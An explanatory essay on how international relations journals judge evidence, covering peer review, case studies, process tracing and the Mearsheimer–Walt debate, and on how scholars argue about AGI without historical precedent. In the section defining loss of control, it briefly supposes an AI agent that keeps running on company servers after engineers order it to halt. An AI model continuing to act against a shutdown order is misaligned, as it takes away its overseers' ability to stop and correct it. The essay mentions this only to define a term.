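# Evidence from historical cases in international relations peer review, and arguments about technologies without precedent

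## What do the terms mean, and how does a paper reach an international relations journal?

International relations (IR) is the academic study of politics between states and other actors across borders, including war and security. Its journals usually expect authors to support claims with past events, such as wars, crises or treaties, which scholars study individually or in sets of hundreds. In recent years, IR scholars and many people outside universities have begun to write about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how it would affect relations between states. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. An author who argues that the arrival of AGI would start a war, or leave nobody in control, has no earlier arrival to cite as evidence. This difficulty is partly philosophical and partly due to how journals choose papers.

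### The field and its journals

Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Is International Relations a Global Discipline?*, defined an IR scholar as anyone affiliated with a university or similar school who teaches or publishes on politics across national borders. They found 12,175 such scholars in 32 countries in 2014. The count left out many researchers in government, think tanks and private firms, so most of an AI company's policy staff would fall outside the field as its own members define it.

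The leading journals include International Organization, International Studies Quarterly (ISQ), International Security, the American Political Science Review (APSR) and Security Studies. In 2011 the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project asked scholars in 20 countries to name the four journals with the most influence on how the field thinks. Of those who named any, 65 percent listed International Organization, 42 percent ISQ, 39 percent International Security, 23 percent APSR and 8 percent Security Studies. Foreign Affairs, a magazine that does not use peer review, got 33 percent. The ranking is old, but 3,466 people responded to the survey, about half of those contacted, according to TRIP's *Faculty Surveys* page.

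The five journals cover different subjects. International Security and Security Studies publish on war and peace. APSR covers all of political science, including IR. ISQ belongs to the International Studies Association. Daniel Nexon, who edited it from 2014 to 2018, wrote in *Reflections on Journal Editing* (2019), a post on the IR blog Duck of Minerva, that its editors therefore have a duty to represent the methods and subjects of the association's whole membership.

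Scholars' careers depend on publishing in these journals. In the 2011 survey, 88 percent of respondents named a sole-authored, peer-reviewed article as one of the three outputs that matter most for advancement, and 86 percent named a sole-authored university press book. *Policy-Relevant Publications and Tenure Decisions in International Relations* (Maliniak, Peterson and Tierney, 2018) used a 2014 survey in which 1,620 US scholars estimated how much their university counts other kinds of writing when it decides on tenure (a permanent post). With an article in a top peer-reviewed journal scored as 100, a policy report came out slightly above 50 and a newspaper or magazine piece slightly above 25. Steve Saideman, an IR scholar, wrote in Duck of Minerva's *The Tyranny of the Big 3?* (2018) that some US departments require an article in APSR or one of two other general political science journals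 for tenure, although those journals publish few IR articles and rarely anything without statistics.

A young scholar with an argument about AGI can therefore submit it to a journal for peer review or write a policy report, which will reach officials sooner but count for about half as much as a journal article. Most respondents thought policy writing should count for more than it does, but that their institutions disagreed.

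### One manuscript, step by step

In a hypothetical manuscript, an author argues that when one state seems about to build AGI, a rival will be tempted to attack first. The author decides to submit it to the journal International Security.

International Security's *Submission Guidelines* suggest a length of 8,000 to 15,000 words and require authors to remove anything that identifies them, since authors and reviewers never learn each other's names. Only the editors see the cover letter. Security Studies' editors return manuscripts of more than 15,000 words without review unless they have granted an exemption, according to the journal's *Guidelines for Contributors*.

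The next step is the desk decision, in which one or more editors read the paper and judge whether it suits the journal. If they think it does not, they issue a desk rejection, which is a refusal without outside review. In Duck of Minerva's *The Decision Letter, Part II* (2019), Nexon distinguished procedural desk rejections (wrong subject, broken citation rules) from substantive ones, in which editors turn away a reviewable paper because they expect reviewers to reject it anyway. A substantive desk rejection spares reviewers some work and authors a wait, but authors don't get reviewers' comments.

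Journals differ in how many editors must agree to a desk rejection. American Political Science Review's *Peer Review Policy* requires at least two to support one on substantive grounds, which include a lack of evidence for the paper's claims. *Gender in the International Studies Quarterly Review Process* (Nedal and Nexon, 2018) described a "single veto" rule at ISQ that let any editor overturn a recommended desk rejection, though often very few editors looked at the paper. From May 2016, ISQ's editors also made the desk decision without seeing the author's name.

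If the manuscript gets this far, International Security sends it to two or three outside scholars, who write reports and recommend an outcome, but the editors decide. The International Studies Association calls reviewers' reports "advisory", and ISQ's editors sometimes declined papers that reviewers wanted revised. Reviewers still have a lot of power in practice. APSR's editors generally want strong support from all or nearly all reviewers, so one firm skeptic may be enough to get a paper rejected.

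Nexon thought that when every report recommends rejection for reasons that look consistent, many editors give the manuscript little further attention and assemble the decision letter from the reports. But two or three reviewers can make the same mistake. If two reviewers of the AGI manuscript both complain that it offers no historical cases, an overworked editor will probably take their agreement as a sign that they are right, and may never ask whether any cases could exist.

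A paper that does well in the first round usually receives an invitation to revise and resubmit, as 22 percent of reviewed papers at ISQ did. The editors should tell the author in their letter which of the reviewers' demands matter most, and the author answers with a memo explaining each change. The author can also dispute demands at this stage, which is probably the best chance to persuade a skeptical reviewer that an analogy or a formal model can take the place of a historical case. None of these journals promises to accept the revised paper, and at ISQ roughly 23 percent of revised papers still failed. International Security's editors decide for each revision whether to send it back to the reviewers or assess it themselves.

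At International Security, papers with positive reviews go to all of the journal's editors, who pick the best of that batch for the next issue. The AGI manuscript could get positive reviews from every reviewer and still be passed over for a stronger paper on the Taiwan Strait. At Security Studies, the senior editors and the editor-in-chief look over every decision. Some journals also issue a conditional acceptance, which can mean anything from near-certain publication to another round of revision.

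A rejected author can appeal, within limits. According to its *Review process* page, International Organization allows ninety days for an appeal and, where possible, has at least two members of the editorial team, one of whom had no part in the original decision, take a second look. American Political Science Review accepts appeals only on narrow grounds, which do not normally include disagreement with the editor.

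Security Studies takes an average of 9 days to reach a first decision and 75 days to reach a first decision after review, according to its *About this journal* page. At International Security the whole process normally takes at least eight months, so a manuscript that arrives in March will ordinarily appear no earlier than the winter issue. By then, any claims in it about what current AI systems can do will be months old.

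Editors are also busier than they were. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026), a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, reports that submissions across fields grew by 33 percent in 2026, compared with 17 percent in 2025, though the smallest and least selective journals grew fastest. Taberez Ahmed Neyazi of the National University of Singapore, reporting on a workshop for editors, wrote that submissions to some journals had doubled in recent years, partly because AI tools make papers easier to write. Busier editors presumably rely more on signals they can check quickly, such as an empty evidence section.

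### The vocabulary of evidence

One old question in the field will serve to explain the terms reviewers use: do democracies fight each other?

A hypothesis is a claim that evidence could count against, for example that two democracies are less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states are. To test this across many countries, a researcher can build a dataset, a table in which each row is one pair of states in one year (Britain and France in 1898, say) and the columns record how democratic each state was and whether the two were at war. The researcher then compares how often war appears in the rows with two democracies and in the remaining rows. This requires deciding how many deaths make a war (a common threshold is 1,000 in battle) and whether a country counts as a democracy if women cannot vote.

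Even if the table shows the expected pattern, it does not show why the pattern exists. To find out, IR scholars often turn to a case study, in which they closely examine one or a few historical episodes to build or test an explanation. In 1898, for example, a small French expedition met a much larger force under British command at Fashoda on the upper Nile. The two countries, both with elected parliaments, came close to war before France withdrew. The outcome fits the hypothesis, and scholars can use a case study to test whether democracy produced it.

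Process tracing is a way to find out. The researcher looks within the case for the steps that the explanation says should be there. If shared democracy kept the peace, the papers of the two cabinets should contain ministers who trusted the other side because it answered to voters, or who thought their own voters would not forgive such a war. If the papers mostly contain ministers counting warships, the explanation is in trouble for this case, whatever the outcome. (France had much the weaker navy, and critics of the democratic explanation make a good deal of that.)

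The trusting ministers are an observable implication of the theory, something that should appear in the record if the theory is true. The low number of wars in the dataset is another. Good implications can be hard to choose, as the study by Maliniak and colleagues shows. They wanted to know whether the United States dominates IR as a discipline, and reasoned that if it does, large numbers of scholars worldwide should have trained there. Among scholars employed outside the United States, just under 12 percent had their highest degree from an American university, compared with about 15 percent from a British one. That seems to count against American dominance. But among scholars who worked neither in the United States nor in the country where they had earned their doctorate, nearly 39 percent had American doctorates, which seems to support it. Both figures come from the same survey, so the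 result depended on which group of scholars they counted.

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Some authors define AGI by performance on cognitive tasks, others by whether a system could do most paid work, and others add a limit on what it may cost to run. The choice matters for evidence because an author with a loose enough definition could hold that the systems of late 2026 already qualify. AGI would then no longer be an unprecedented event, meaning an event of a kind that has never occurred. Under a strict definition, it may be years away. It is hard to judge a claim about AGI without knowing which definition the author uses.

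Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive domain. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because only some arguments depend on the latter. A country could lose millions of office jobs to AI that only matches people, but the argument that one state could use AI to disarm all the others at once probably requires much more capable AI.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, and the term covers events of very different sizes. If an AI agent kept running on a company's servers for an afternoon after engineers had ordered it to halt, the loss would be brief and local. If no government or company could ever again correct or shut down its AI systems, the loss would be lasting and general. An author who writes only "loss of control" can shift from the first meaning to the second without noticing,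 and this becomes easier as AI incidents accumulate.

### Three kinds of claim

The invented manuscript's thesis is that a state will be tempted to strike a rival that is about to build AGI. This thesis contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

A capability claim is about what the technology will be able to do and when. The author assumes that engineers can build AGI and that outsiders could tell when a rival was close. IR scholars have no special means of checking such a claim, so they mostly have to take it from computer scientists, who can test today's systems and extrapolate.

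An anticipation claim is about how states behave while they expect the technology. The thesis holds only if leaders take the prospect of AGI seriously enough to risk a war over it.

An aftermath claim is about what happens once the technology exists, for example that the first owner of AGI would gain a lead nobody could later close. A rival has a reason to strike early only if that claim is true.

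Only the anticipation claim can have direct historical cases before AGI arrives, because the period of expectation comes first and leaves documents behind. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted the sale of advanced computer chips to China. A researcher can use process tracing to investigate whether the officials responsible had in mind something like AGI or ordinary military computing, as far as officials will talk and archives are open. An anticipation claim can be true even if AGI never comes, since states can race and threaten each other over a machine that nobody manages to build.

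The other two cannot be tested yet, because no one can observe what AGI does until somebody has built it, and its effects on the balance of power would take longer to appear. Until then, an author who wants historical support must use another event, such as the invention of the atomic bomb, and argue that it resembles AGI in the ways that matter. The author can therefore supply the cases a reviewer asks for in only one part of the argument.

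The author can go wrong here too. A manuscript might show, from interviews and leaked memos, that officials in two capitals are afraid of falling behind. That is good evidence that they might act rashly, but it is no evidence that the first state to build AGI would gain a lead the other could never close.

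## What do IR editors and reviewers accept as evidence, and why?

The editors of International Security, Security Studies and APSR all publish criteria for manuscripts, and none of these criteria require historical cases. Reviewers often expect cases anyway. They learned to in graduate school, and there are good reasons for the habit. But the published criteria allow an author writing about AGI more freedom in how to support an argument than reviewers' expectations suggest.

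### The written criteria

The editors of International Security sort articles into policy, theory, history and technology. A theory article may "propose, test, refine, or apply" a theory about the use, threat or control of force, so under these criteria an author can propose a theory without testing it. Policy articles analyze current security problems. Only the history category calls for new information about past events or a new reading of them. The hypothetical manuscript about attacking a rival close to AGI could be submitted as policy or theory.

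The editors do turn away many short, undocumented papers that consist mostly of opinion and advocacy. They favor originality, important topics, and articles that people will still read with interest a decade later. The AGI manuscript would do well on originality and importance but badly on shelf life. An author can partly fix this by basing the argument on how states behave and leaving out the test scores of this year's AI models.

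Teresa Johnson (1991), in *Writing for International Security*, named four criteria that the journal's editors apply: subject, policy relevance, readability, and scholarly standards of evidence and argument. To meet the standards of evidence, authors should state the limits of their claims, document their facts, answer legitimate counterarguments, and explain their evidence fully enough for readers to judge whether they selected it fairly. An author can do all this without a historical case. Johnson complained in a footnote that a surprising number of submissions were more polemical than well argued.

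Security Studies is less suited to policy arguments. Its editors describe it as "not a policy journal", although they encourage authors to spell out what their findings mean for policy. Articles may present original empirical research, but they may also "critically engage core theoretical concepts", which leaves room for theory without new cases. The editors reject pure description, so they would turn down a careful history of American chip export controls if it answered no wider question.

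The *Author instructions* of the *American Political Science Review* (APSR) ask for "problem-driven scholarship" that uses whatever method suits the problem. The journal's editors write in *Notes from the Editors* (2025) that they do not require authors to test a formal model with data. They want to know where else a finding would apply, and they suggest that papers mostly about current events may fit better in a more specialized journal. A general theory of how states act when a rival nears a decisive technology would therefore suit APSR better than an analysis of the United States and China in 2026.

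All three journals allow theory without new cases, but only *International Security* plainly welcomes policy articles. In *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, Sean Lynn-Jones, who edited the journal for more than two decades, attributes this partly to its home at a public policy school, its endowment, and its independence from any academic association, but he gives most weight to its editors' choices.

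American Political Science Review's *Preparing your materials* also describes two procedures that matter here. In a registered report, the editors evaluate a research plan before anyone analyzes the data, which could suit someone planning to survey officials about AGI. An author whose paper is rejected after review has four weeks to transfer it, with the reviewers' reports, to one of several other journals, including ISQ and the Texas National Security Review. The transfer may save months, but the new journal will also receive any reviewer's complaint about missing cases.

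### The article that reviewers know how to judge

In 2013, shortly before he became editor of ISQ, Daniel Nexon described on Duck of Minerva a style of qualitative article that most people in the field agree on. The author presents a puzzle, discusses rival explanations and offers a new one. The author then sets out what evidence to expect if each explanation is right, and checks those expectations against one to three cases.

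The Fashoda crisis would fit this format, with French naval weakness as the rival to shared democracy in explaining why Britain and France did not go to war. A reviewer who knows little about the crisis can still check whether the author treated the rival explanation fairly and whether the documents support the conclusion.

The AGI manuscript can include a puzzle, rival explanations and a list of expected evidence, but it cannot include the case the format calls for, in which a state actually built AGI. Nexon thought some scholarly communities had much better developed conventions than others for showing what good work looks like, and he was unsure how authors from the rest could demonstrate quality to outsiders. Arguments about unprecedented events have no settled format, so a reviewer has to decide what a good one would look like before judging the manuscript. An unpaid reviewer with a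 deadline may well fall back on the format they know.

### What the journals publish

*International Relations in the US Academy* (Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues, 2011) compares what leading journals publish with what scholars say they do. It uses TRIP's database of 2,806 articles from 12 journals between 1980 and 2007, about half of what those journals published on IR, and a 2008 survey that 1,719 US scholars answered. Jason Sharman and Catherine Weaver later classified books in a similar way, and Weaver reported early results on Duck of Minerva.

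| What was counted | Quantitative | Qualitative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in 12 journals, 2006 | 53% | 29% | Maliniak and colleagues |
| Books, 2000–2010 | 9.3% | 58% | Duck of Minerva |
| US scholars' main method, 2008 | 23% | 68% | Maliniak and colleagues |

Qualitative scholars were thus far more common in the profession than in its leading journals. Maliniak and colleagues saw what looked like a strong bias against qualitative work. The gap could also arise because qualitative scholars put more of their effort into books, or because someone with a finished dataset can write several articles from it. Nedal and Nexon used ISQ's own records from 2013 to 2017 and found no significant difference by method in first decisions after peer review. That counts against bias among ISQ's reviewers in those years, but the records leave out scholars who never submitted to the journal.

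Half of the surveyed scholars under 30 named statistics as their main method, compared with 8 percent of those over 65. The younger group is now in its forties and presumably does much of the reviewing.

The figures for articles without cases or data are more encouraging for an author writing about AGI. TRIP's coders had a category for articles that discuss IR or its theories without significant empirical evidence or a formal model. These made up 23 percent of articles in Security Studies, 41 percent in the European Journal of International Relations, and 29 percent of the IR articles published in APSR after 2002. However, their share generally declined across the 12 journals.

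*Is Multi-Method Research More Convincing Than Single-Method Research* contains the newest count of this size, covering 9,033 articles from 1980 to 2018. About one in seven (1,304) were purely conceptual or mainly about methods. So leading journals do publish such work, though I expect few of these articles predict the effects of a technology nobody has built.

The same study looked at articles that combine statistics with qualitative evidence, usually case studies. Their share was 4.1 percent over the whole period and 7.5 percent in 2014–2018. Over the whole period, they received about 17 percent fewer citations than purely statistical articles, controlling for differences such as journal and age, but the gap was no longer significant among articles from 2009 on. Citations are only a rough measure of how convincing an article is, but the study concludes that editors and reviewers should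 be more hesitant to ask authors for additional methods. An author told to add a quick historical case to an argument about AGI could cite that conclusion in the reply to reviewers.

### How much gets rejected, and when

Journals with similar acceptance rates can reject papers at different stages. In 2014, ISQ's editors desk-rejected 46.2 percent of submissions and accepted 8.9 percent, according to *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers*. At the American Journal of Political Science, the figures were 20.7 and 9.6 percent. Authors submitting to ISQ therefore had to persuade the editors first, probably with the abstract and introduction, while those submitting to the other journal usually received reviewers' reports. More recently, Security Studies lists an acceptance rate of 11 percent.

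*Notes from the Editors* (2019) summarizes 21,238 reviewer recommendations to APSR from July 2007 to September 2019. In the first round, about 82 percent of reports raised major concerns or recommended rejection, and only 4 percent recommended publication. The editors had already rejected about a third of submissions without sending them to reviewers. In 2018–19 they invited revisions of about 6 percent of submissions.

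A harsh report is therefore the normal result at APSR, even for papers full of cases and data. An author whose reviewers complain about missing cases may conclude that the topic was hopeless, when the paper would probably have been rejected anyway. We don't know how often missing cases lead to rejection, because none of these figures includes the reasons. Yoder and Bramlett found in *What Happens at the Journal Office Stays at the Journal Office* (2011) that political science journals collected and released little data on submissions. Nexon complained in Duck of Minerva's *Talking Academic Journals* (2013) that IR scholars seldom study their own peer review.

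### Where the expectation came from

The best-known source is *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), by the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, which became standard reading in graduate courses. It argues that good case studies and good statistical studies follow the same logic. In both, the researcher should start from a hypothesis and look for as many of its observable implications as possible.

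They did not think this ruled out unique events. One of their examples was the extinction of the dinosaurs. Scientists who suspected a collision with an object from space reasoned that it should have left a layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, and looked for it. But the arrival of AGI has left no such traces to look for, because it hasn't happened yet.

The expectation is older than their book. Johnson's 1991 guide already pointed authors to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and to a 1979 essay on comparing cases by the political scientist Alexander George. George advised asking the same questions of every case, so that an author cannot discuss public opinion only where it helps the argument. He and Andrew Bennett later expanded this into a standard textbook on case studies, which also did much to spread process tracing.

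Barbara Geddes, who studies comparative politics, showed in 1990 that choosing cases by their outcome can mislead researchers. Some scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, where governments repressed labor unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes added the developing countries that had not grown quickly, many of which also repressed unions, the relationship largely disappeared.

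An author writing about AGI can easily make the same mistake by citing only Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as evidence that states attack rivals who are close to a decisive weapon. To learn how strong the temptation to attack is, the author also has to count the states that watched a rival build the bomb and did nothing.

Stephen Van Evera's 1997 guide for students of political science explains how to judge how much a piece of evidence proves. Suppose an author claims that fear of AGI drove the American chip controls of October 2022. The officials responsible must at least have heard of AGI. If they hadn't, the claim is false, but showing that they had wouldn't prove it. Van Evera called this a hoop test. A memo from the time in which officials gave AGI as the reason would be a "smoking gun", because it would be hard to explain in any other way, but the lack of such a memo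 would not refute the claim.

Some claims cannot fail any test. If an author writes that AGI will bring war unless states cooperate, a war would confirm the claim, and the author could attribute any peace to cooperation. To make the claim testable, the author has to say in advance what would count as cooperation and how much would be enough to prevent war.

Reviewers in security studies also have reason to be demanding because exaggerated threats have done real damage. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials presented a frightening case about Iraqi weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. In a 2004 article in International Security, Chaim Kaufmann examined how that case had survived public debate. Reviewers can reasonably demand evidence as a defense against exaggeration, because people who warn of a new danger often have budgets, careers or companies that depend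 on it. Some of the people who warn about AGI, for example, work for companies that are building it.

Requiring a precedent is an imperfect safeguard against inflated threats. Officials can also inflate a threat with a badly chosen precedent, as they have often done with Hitler and the Munich agreement of 1938. A reviewer who rejects every claim without a precedent will avoid many false alarms but will also miss any danger that really is new.

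### Mearsheimer and Walt's attack

John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt are two of IR's best-known realists, scholars who explain world politics mainly by competition for power. In *Leaving Theory Behind* (2013), they argued that the field had come to care too much about testing hypotheses and too little about the theories behind them.

Mearsheimer and Walt defined a theory as a simplified picture of some part of the world that states what causes what, and why. They insisted that its assumptions must be at least roughly true. Some social scientists hold that false assumptions do no harm as long as the predictions are right. Mearsheimer and Walt thought this view encourages researchers to measure whether two things are correlated and stop there.

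In "simplistic hypothesis testing," as they called it, a researcher typically picks an outcome, such as war, and lists some factors that might affect it. The researcher then finds or builds a dataset and runs a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome when the others are held constant. If a factor passes the statistical test, the researcher reports a finding, often with only a sentence or two on why the factor should matter.

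They gave several reasons why this produces bad results. One is that a researcher without a theory does not know which factors to include. Suppose that fear makes states buy weapons and that the weapons then make war more likely. A researcher who holds weapons purchases constant will find that fear has little effect, although it started the process.

The problem is subtler in Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's study of deterrence, which used past crises to test what makes a state's threats to protect an ally succeed. James Fearon pointed out that states choose which crises to enter. A government that expects firm resistance usually doesn't start a crisis, so the most successful deterrence never appears in the data. When Fearon reinterpreted the data to account for this, he got different and more consistent results.

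Researchers may also measure the wrong thing. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued that democracies fight well partly because a liberal culture produces soldiers who show initiative. But their measure of initiative seems to have recorded which side's commander attacked first in a battle, and that reveals little about the soldiers. In other cases the data are poor. Estimates of excess civilian deaths after the 2003 invasion of Iraq ran from under 100,000 to about 1.2 million, even though the war was one of the most closely watched in history.

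Mearsheimer and Walt also complained that the findings do not fit together. In one article, Jason Lyall found that indiscriminate Russian violence reduced insurgent attacks in Chechnya. In another, he found that sweeps by Chechen forces worked better than Russian sweeps because the Chechen forces were more discriminating. Mearsheimer and Walt granted that the two results could be reconciled, but thought this would take a theory, which neither article supplied.

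Part of their argument bears directly on AGI. They wrote that statistical tests need cases, and that some of the field's most important subjects, such as nuclear war, have few or none. (They mentioned Gary King and Langche Zeng's methods for rare events, which still need some events.) A researcher who projects past findings forward also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and knowing when that assumption holds requires a theory. They concluded that theory is especially valuable in new situations with few precedents.

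They blamed the trend mostly on career incentives. They argued that doctoral programs can teach almost anyone to run a regression, but that no one knows how to teach originality. Universities that count publications and citations also reward people who can get many articles out of one dataset. They saw *Designing Social Inquiry* as the template for this kind of work. They suggested that hiring committees judge candidates on three or four works, but did not expect this to change much.

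This article is a poor justification for skipping the evidence in a paper about AGI. Mearsheimer and Walt called hypothesis testing a core part of social science, and they wanted theories with precise concepts, a stated mechanism, clear limits and predictions that could prove false. They dismissed the domino theory, the Cold War idea that one country's fall to communism would topple its neighbors, as a "folk theory" because its proponents never worked out these details. They would dismiss many arguments about an AI race for the same reason. They also insisted on realistic assumptions, and nobody can yet check whether an author's assumptions about AGI are realistic.

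### Replies from the publication data

Steve Saideman tested their claims against TRIP's data in a 2013 reply on Duck of Minerva. He counted articles that argued from one of the field's grand theories, such as realism or liberalism, and found that journals were publishing about as many as before. Their share had fallen because there were more journals and more articles of other kinds. Quantitative articles had increased, but only to rough parity with the rest. Articles based on grand theory also drew more citations over the whole period, although the difference was not statistically significant for 2005–2011. This counts against the claim that careerists should avoid theory. Saideman added, from experience, that building a dataset is slow and difficult.

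He developed the reply in *The Apparent Decline of the IR Paradigms* (2018), arguing that the case for theory's decline rested on perceptions rather than data. That seems fair about the trend, since Mearsheimer and Walt relied on examples they had chosen. But they had asked experts to point them to the best work, which makes the flaws they found more telling.

But Saideman's counts don't settle whether the theory in a typical article is any good. Mearsheimer and Walt knew that the share of articles with no theory had dropped from 47 percent in 1980 to 7 percent in 2006. They complained that many authors mention a theory and then make little use of it, which can't be measured by counting labels. Someone would have to read a large random sample of articles and judge how well each test fits its theory. Until then, Mearsheimer and Walt's criticisms of particular studies look stronger than their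 account of where the field is heading.

### Journals and traditions with other standards

Contributors to International Theory do not need a dataset or a set of cases. The journal, which Cambridge University Press launched in 2009, publishes theoretical work on world politics, including its legal and moral sides. The aims listed by International Studies Quarterly (2014) also covered theoretical and normative subjects (normative work asks what states or people ought to do). An author could argue there about whether a state may ever attack another to stop it from building AGI. Reviewers would judge the paper on its reasoning, and a regression would add little.

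The European Journal of International Relations differs more fundamentally from the American journals because much less of its work is positivist. TRIP's coders called an article positivist if it treated its claims as testable, looked for causes and aimed at something like the scientific method. In 2006, about 43 percent of the journal's articles were positivist, compared with over 90 percent in the other 11 journals combined. Among scholars surveyed in 2008, 65 percent of those in the US called their own work positivist, while most of those in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa did not. TRIP's database leaves out the field's critical journals, so its figures make the discipline look more uniform than it is.

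Much of the work outside positivism is interpretive. It studies what events and ideas mean to the people involved. One well-known approach, securitization theory, examines how speakers present something as a threat to survival to justify emergency measures, and whether their audience accepts this. A scholar could use it to study how officials and AI executives came to describe AGI as a race that their country must win. The speeches, strategy papers and hearings already exist, so the scholar would have plenty of direct evidence. Reviewers would ask whether the interpretation fits the texts and their context, and whether the scholar had considered how their own position shaped it.

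Such a study could support only a claim about how states behave while they expect AGI. An author who wants to argue that AGI is in fact dangerous may find these reviewers as hard to persuade as the positivists, because many of them will ask who gains from calling it dangerous.

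## How do IR scholars who write about AGI support their claims?

Referee reports are confidential, so there is little direct evidence of how reviewers treat papers about AGI. The idea that reviewers count a lack of historical cases against these papers is an inference from the journals' criteria, reviewers' training, and what IR scholars have published so far.

Much of the work by IR scholars on AGI has appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that IR scholars have focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, meaning systems limited to particular tasks. Their own paper is a preprint that names no journal. Much of the refereed work they cite on losing control of AI appeared in philosophy and AI ethics journals, such as *Philosophical Studies* and *AI & Society*. An early exception is Kareem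 Ayoub and Kenneth Payne's 2016 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Rendall et al. cite it on the danger that people and an advanced AI might each have reason to strike first. The published record does not show whether IR journals have rejected such papers or IR scholars have seldom written them.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers written for two research organizations, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The editors let each author define AGI and edited the papers only lightly, though RAND applies its own quality checks. Perry World House also published some shorter essays that November. Together, the papers and essays give a fair idea of what IR scholars offer as evidence when they don't have to follow a journal's format.

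### Past wars and existing nuclear weapons

Some of these scholars make claims about what a state could do once it had AGI. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says he is not equipped to judge how soon AGI might arrive. He uses evidence from past wars to argue that AGI would give an army real advantages, but that these would be easy to overstate.

Weisiger uses Germany's defeat of France in 1940 to argue that even if an AGI made better decisions than human commanders, it would still have to gamble. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have lost. Capable opponents also make themselves unpredictable on purpose, so even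 a perfect intelligence would lose a good share of the time.

An AGI would certainly make faster decisions, but Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and netting. Any system that gives one army an advantage becomes a priority target for the other, so an army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing expensive equipment. And winning battles may not be enough. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted.

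These cases differ a lot in how well they support the argument. Afghanistan is the most useful, because the obstacle there was political resistance, which AGI would face whether or not it resembled any earlier technology, unless it could change people's minds on a large scale. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests, while Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Reconciling a population to foreign rule would still be much harder than out-arguing an expert.

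The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence. Neither side is far ahead, so each can soon copy or block much of what the other invents. In the Iraq War of 2003, an army unprepared for modern battle had no real chance against an elite one. A war between a state with AGI and an advanced state without it might look like either, depending on how large the gap was. Weisiger expects a fairly small gap, partly because AI well short of AGI could give armies many of the benefits of speed, but this is a judgment about technology that neither war can confirm.

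The France example is one victory that depended on a gamble, which does not show that all great victories do. A reviewer who applied Geddes's warning about choosing cases by their outcome would ask for a wider set of cases, including wars in which the winner took few risks.

At the other extreme, Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University Press, expects AI beyond human ability within about a decade and an "immediate and total disruption to strategic thought". If the disruption were total, no past war could be evidence for or against the claim, and Zweibelson would have to support it entirely with evidence about the technology.

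James Fearon, who pointed out the problem with testing deterrence on crises that states chose to enter, argues in his chapter that existing nuclear weapons would limit what a state with AGI could do. This use of history differs from that of the many writers who compare AGI to the atomic bomb.

Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy its cities. A nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, a state with AGI could become far richer than a nuclear-armed rival and still not dare to invade it.

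AGI could change this only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons, or a near-perfect defense against them. The first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. The rival could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's country. Fearon points out that smugglers already get huge volumes of drugs past border controls. Worries about American missile defense also seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defenses would not stop.

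Fearon objects to assuming that AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. Under that assumption, a threat can always defeat the proposed defense, and policy discussion becomes pointless. He suggests asking what even a superintelligence could not do. If a general chooses between two attack routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. A superintelligence also could not predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because that depends on too many events that nobody can observe.

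Fearon's argument makes the best use of history of those discussed here. Nuclear weapons exist now, so he does not have to show that AGI resembles them. His argument depends on the threatened state having time to respond, and he grants that AGI might weaken existing nuclear forces before their owners adapt. It also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons. He writes that he has no considered views on whether AI systems might themselves become a threat to global security, so the chapter provides no evidence either way on loss of control.

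### Is AGI coming at all?

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) disputes the premise that Weisiger and Fearon accept for the sake of argument. He thinks that stories about AGI are self-contradictory, and that any conclusion can be drawn from a contradiction.

According to the principle of explosion in logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a statement P is both true and false. Because P is true, "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. Because P is also false, Q must be true. Q could be the claim that AGI will destroy humanity or the claim that it will end all war.

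Lindsay's main example is a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. They write that AI will become a key determinant of world order, but also that it is a destabilizing force. They say leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, but also that machines will kill people with great precision and little uncertainty.

These passages are in tension, but they do not logically contradict each other. A technology can upset one order and help decide the next, and a weapon can precisely hit a target that a misinformed leader chose. Even if the book did contradict itself, arguments that do not depend on it, such as Fearon's, would be unaffected.

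Lindsay also objects that AI companies, defense contractors and government offices all profit from talk of AGI, whether hopeful or frightening. He quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion in total investment in American data centers by 2029. These interests don't show that the claims about AGI are false.

Lindsay then puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". His reasons are philosophical. He thinks AGI stories are based on a misunderstanding of what intelligence is, and that computers cannot care about anything or make real commitments. But this is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and he has no more cases to support it than the people he criticizes. He admits that a short essay cannot fully address the questions behind it.

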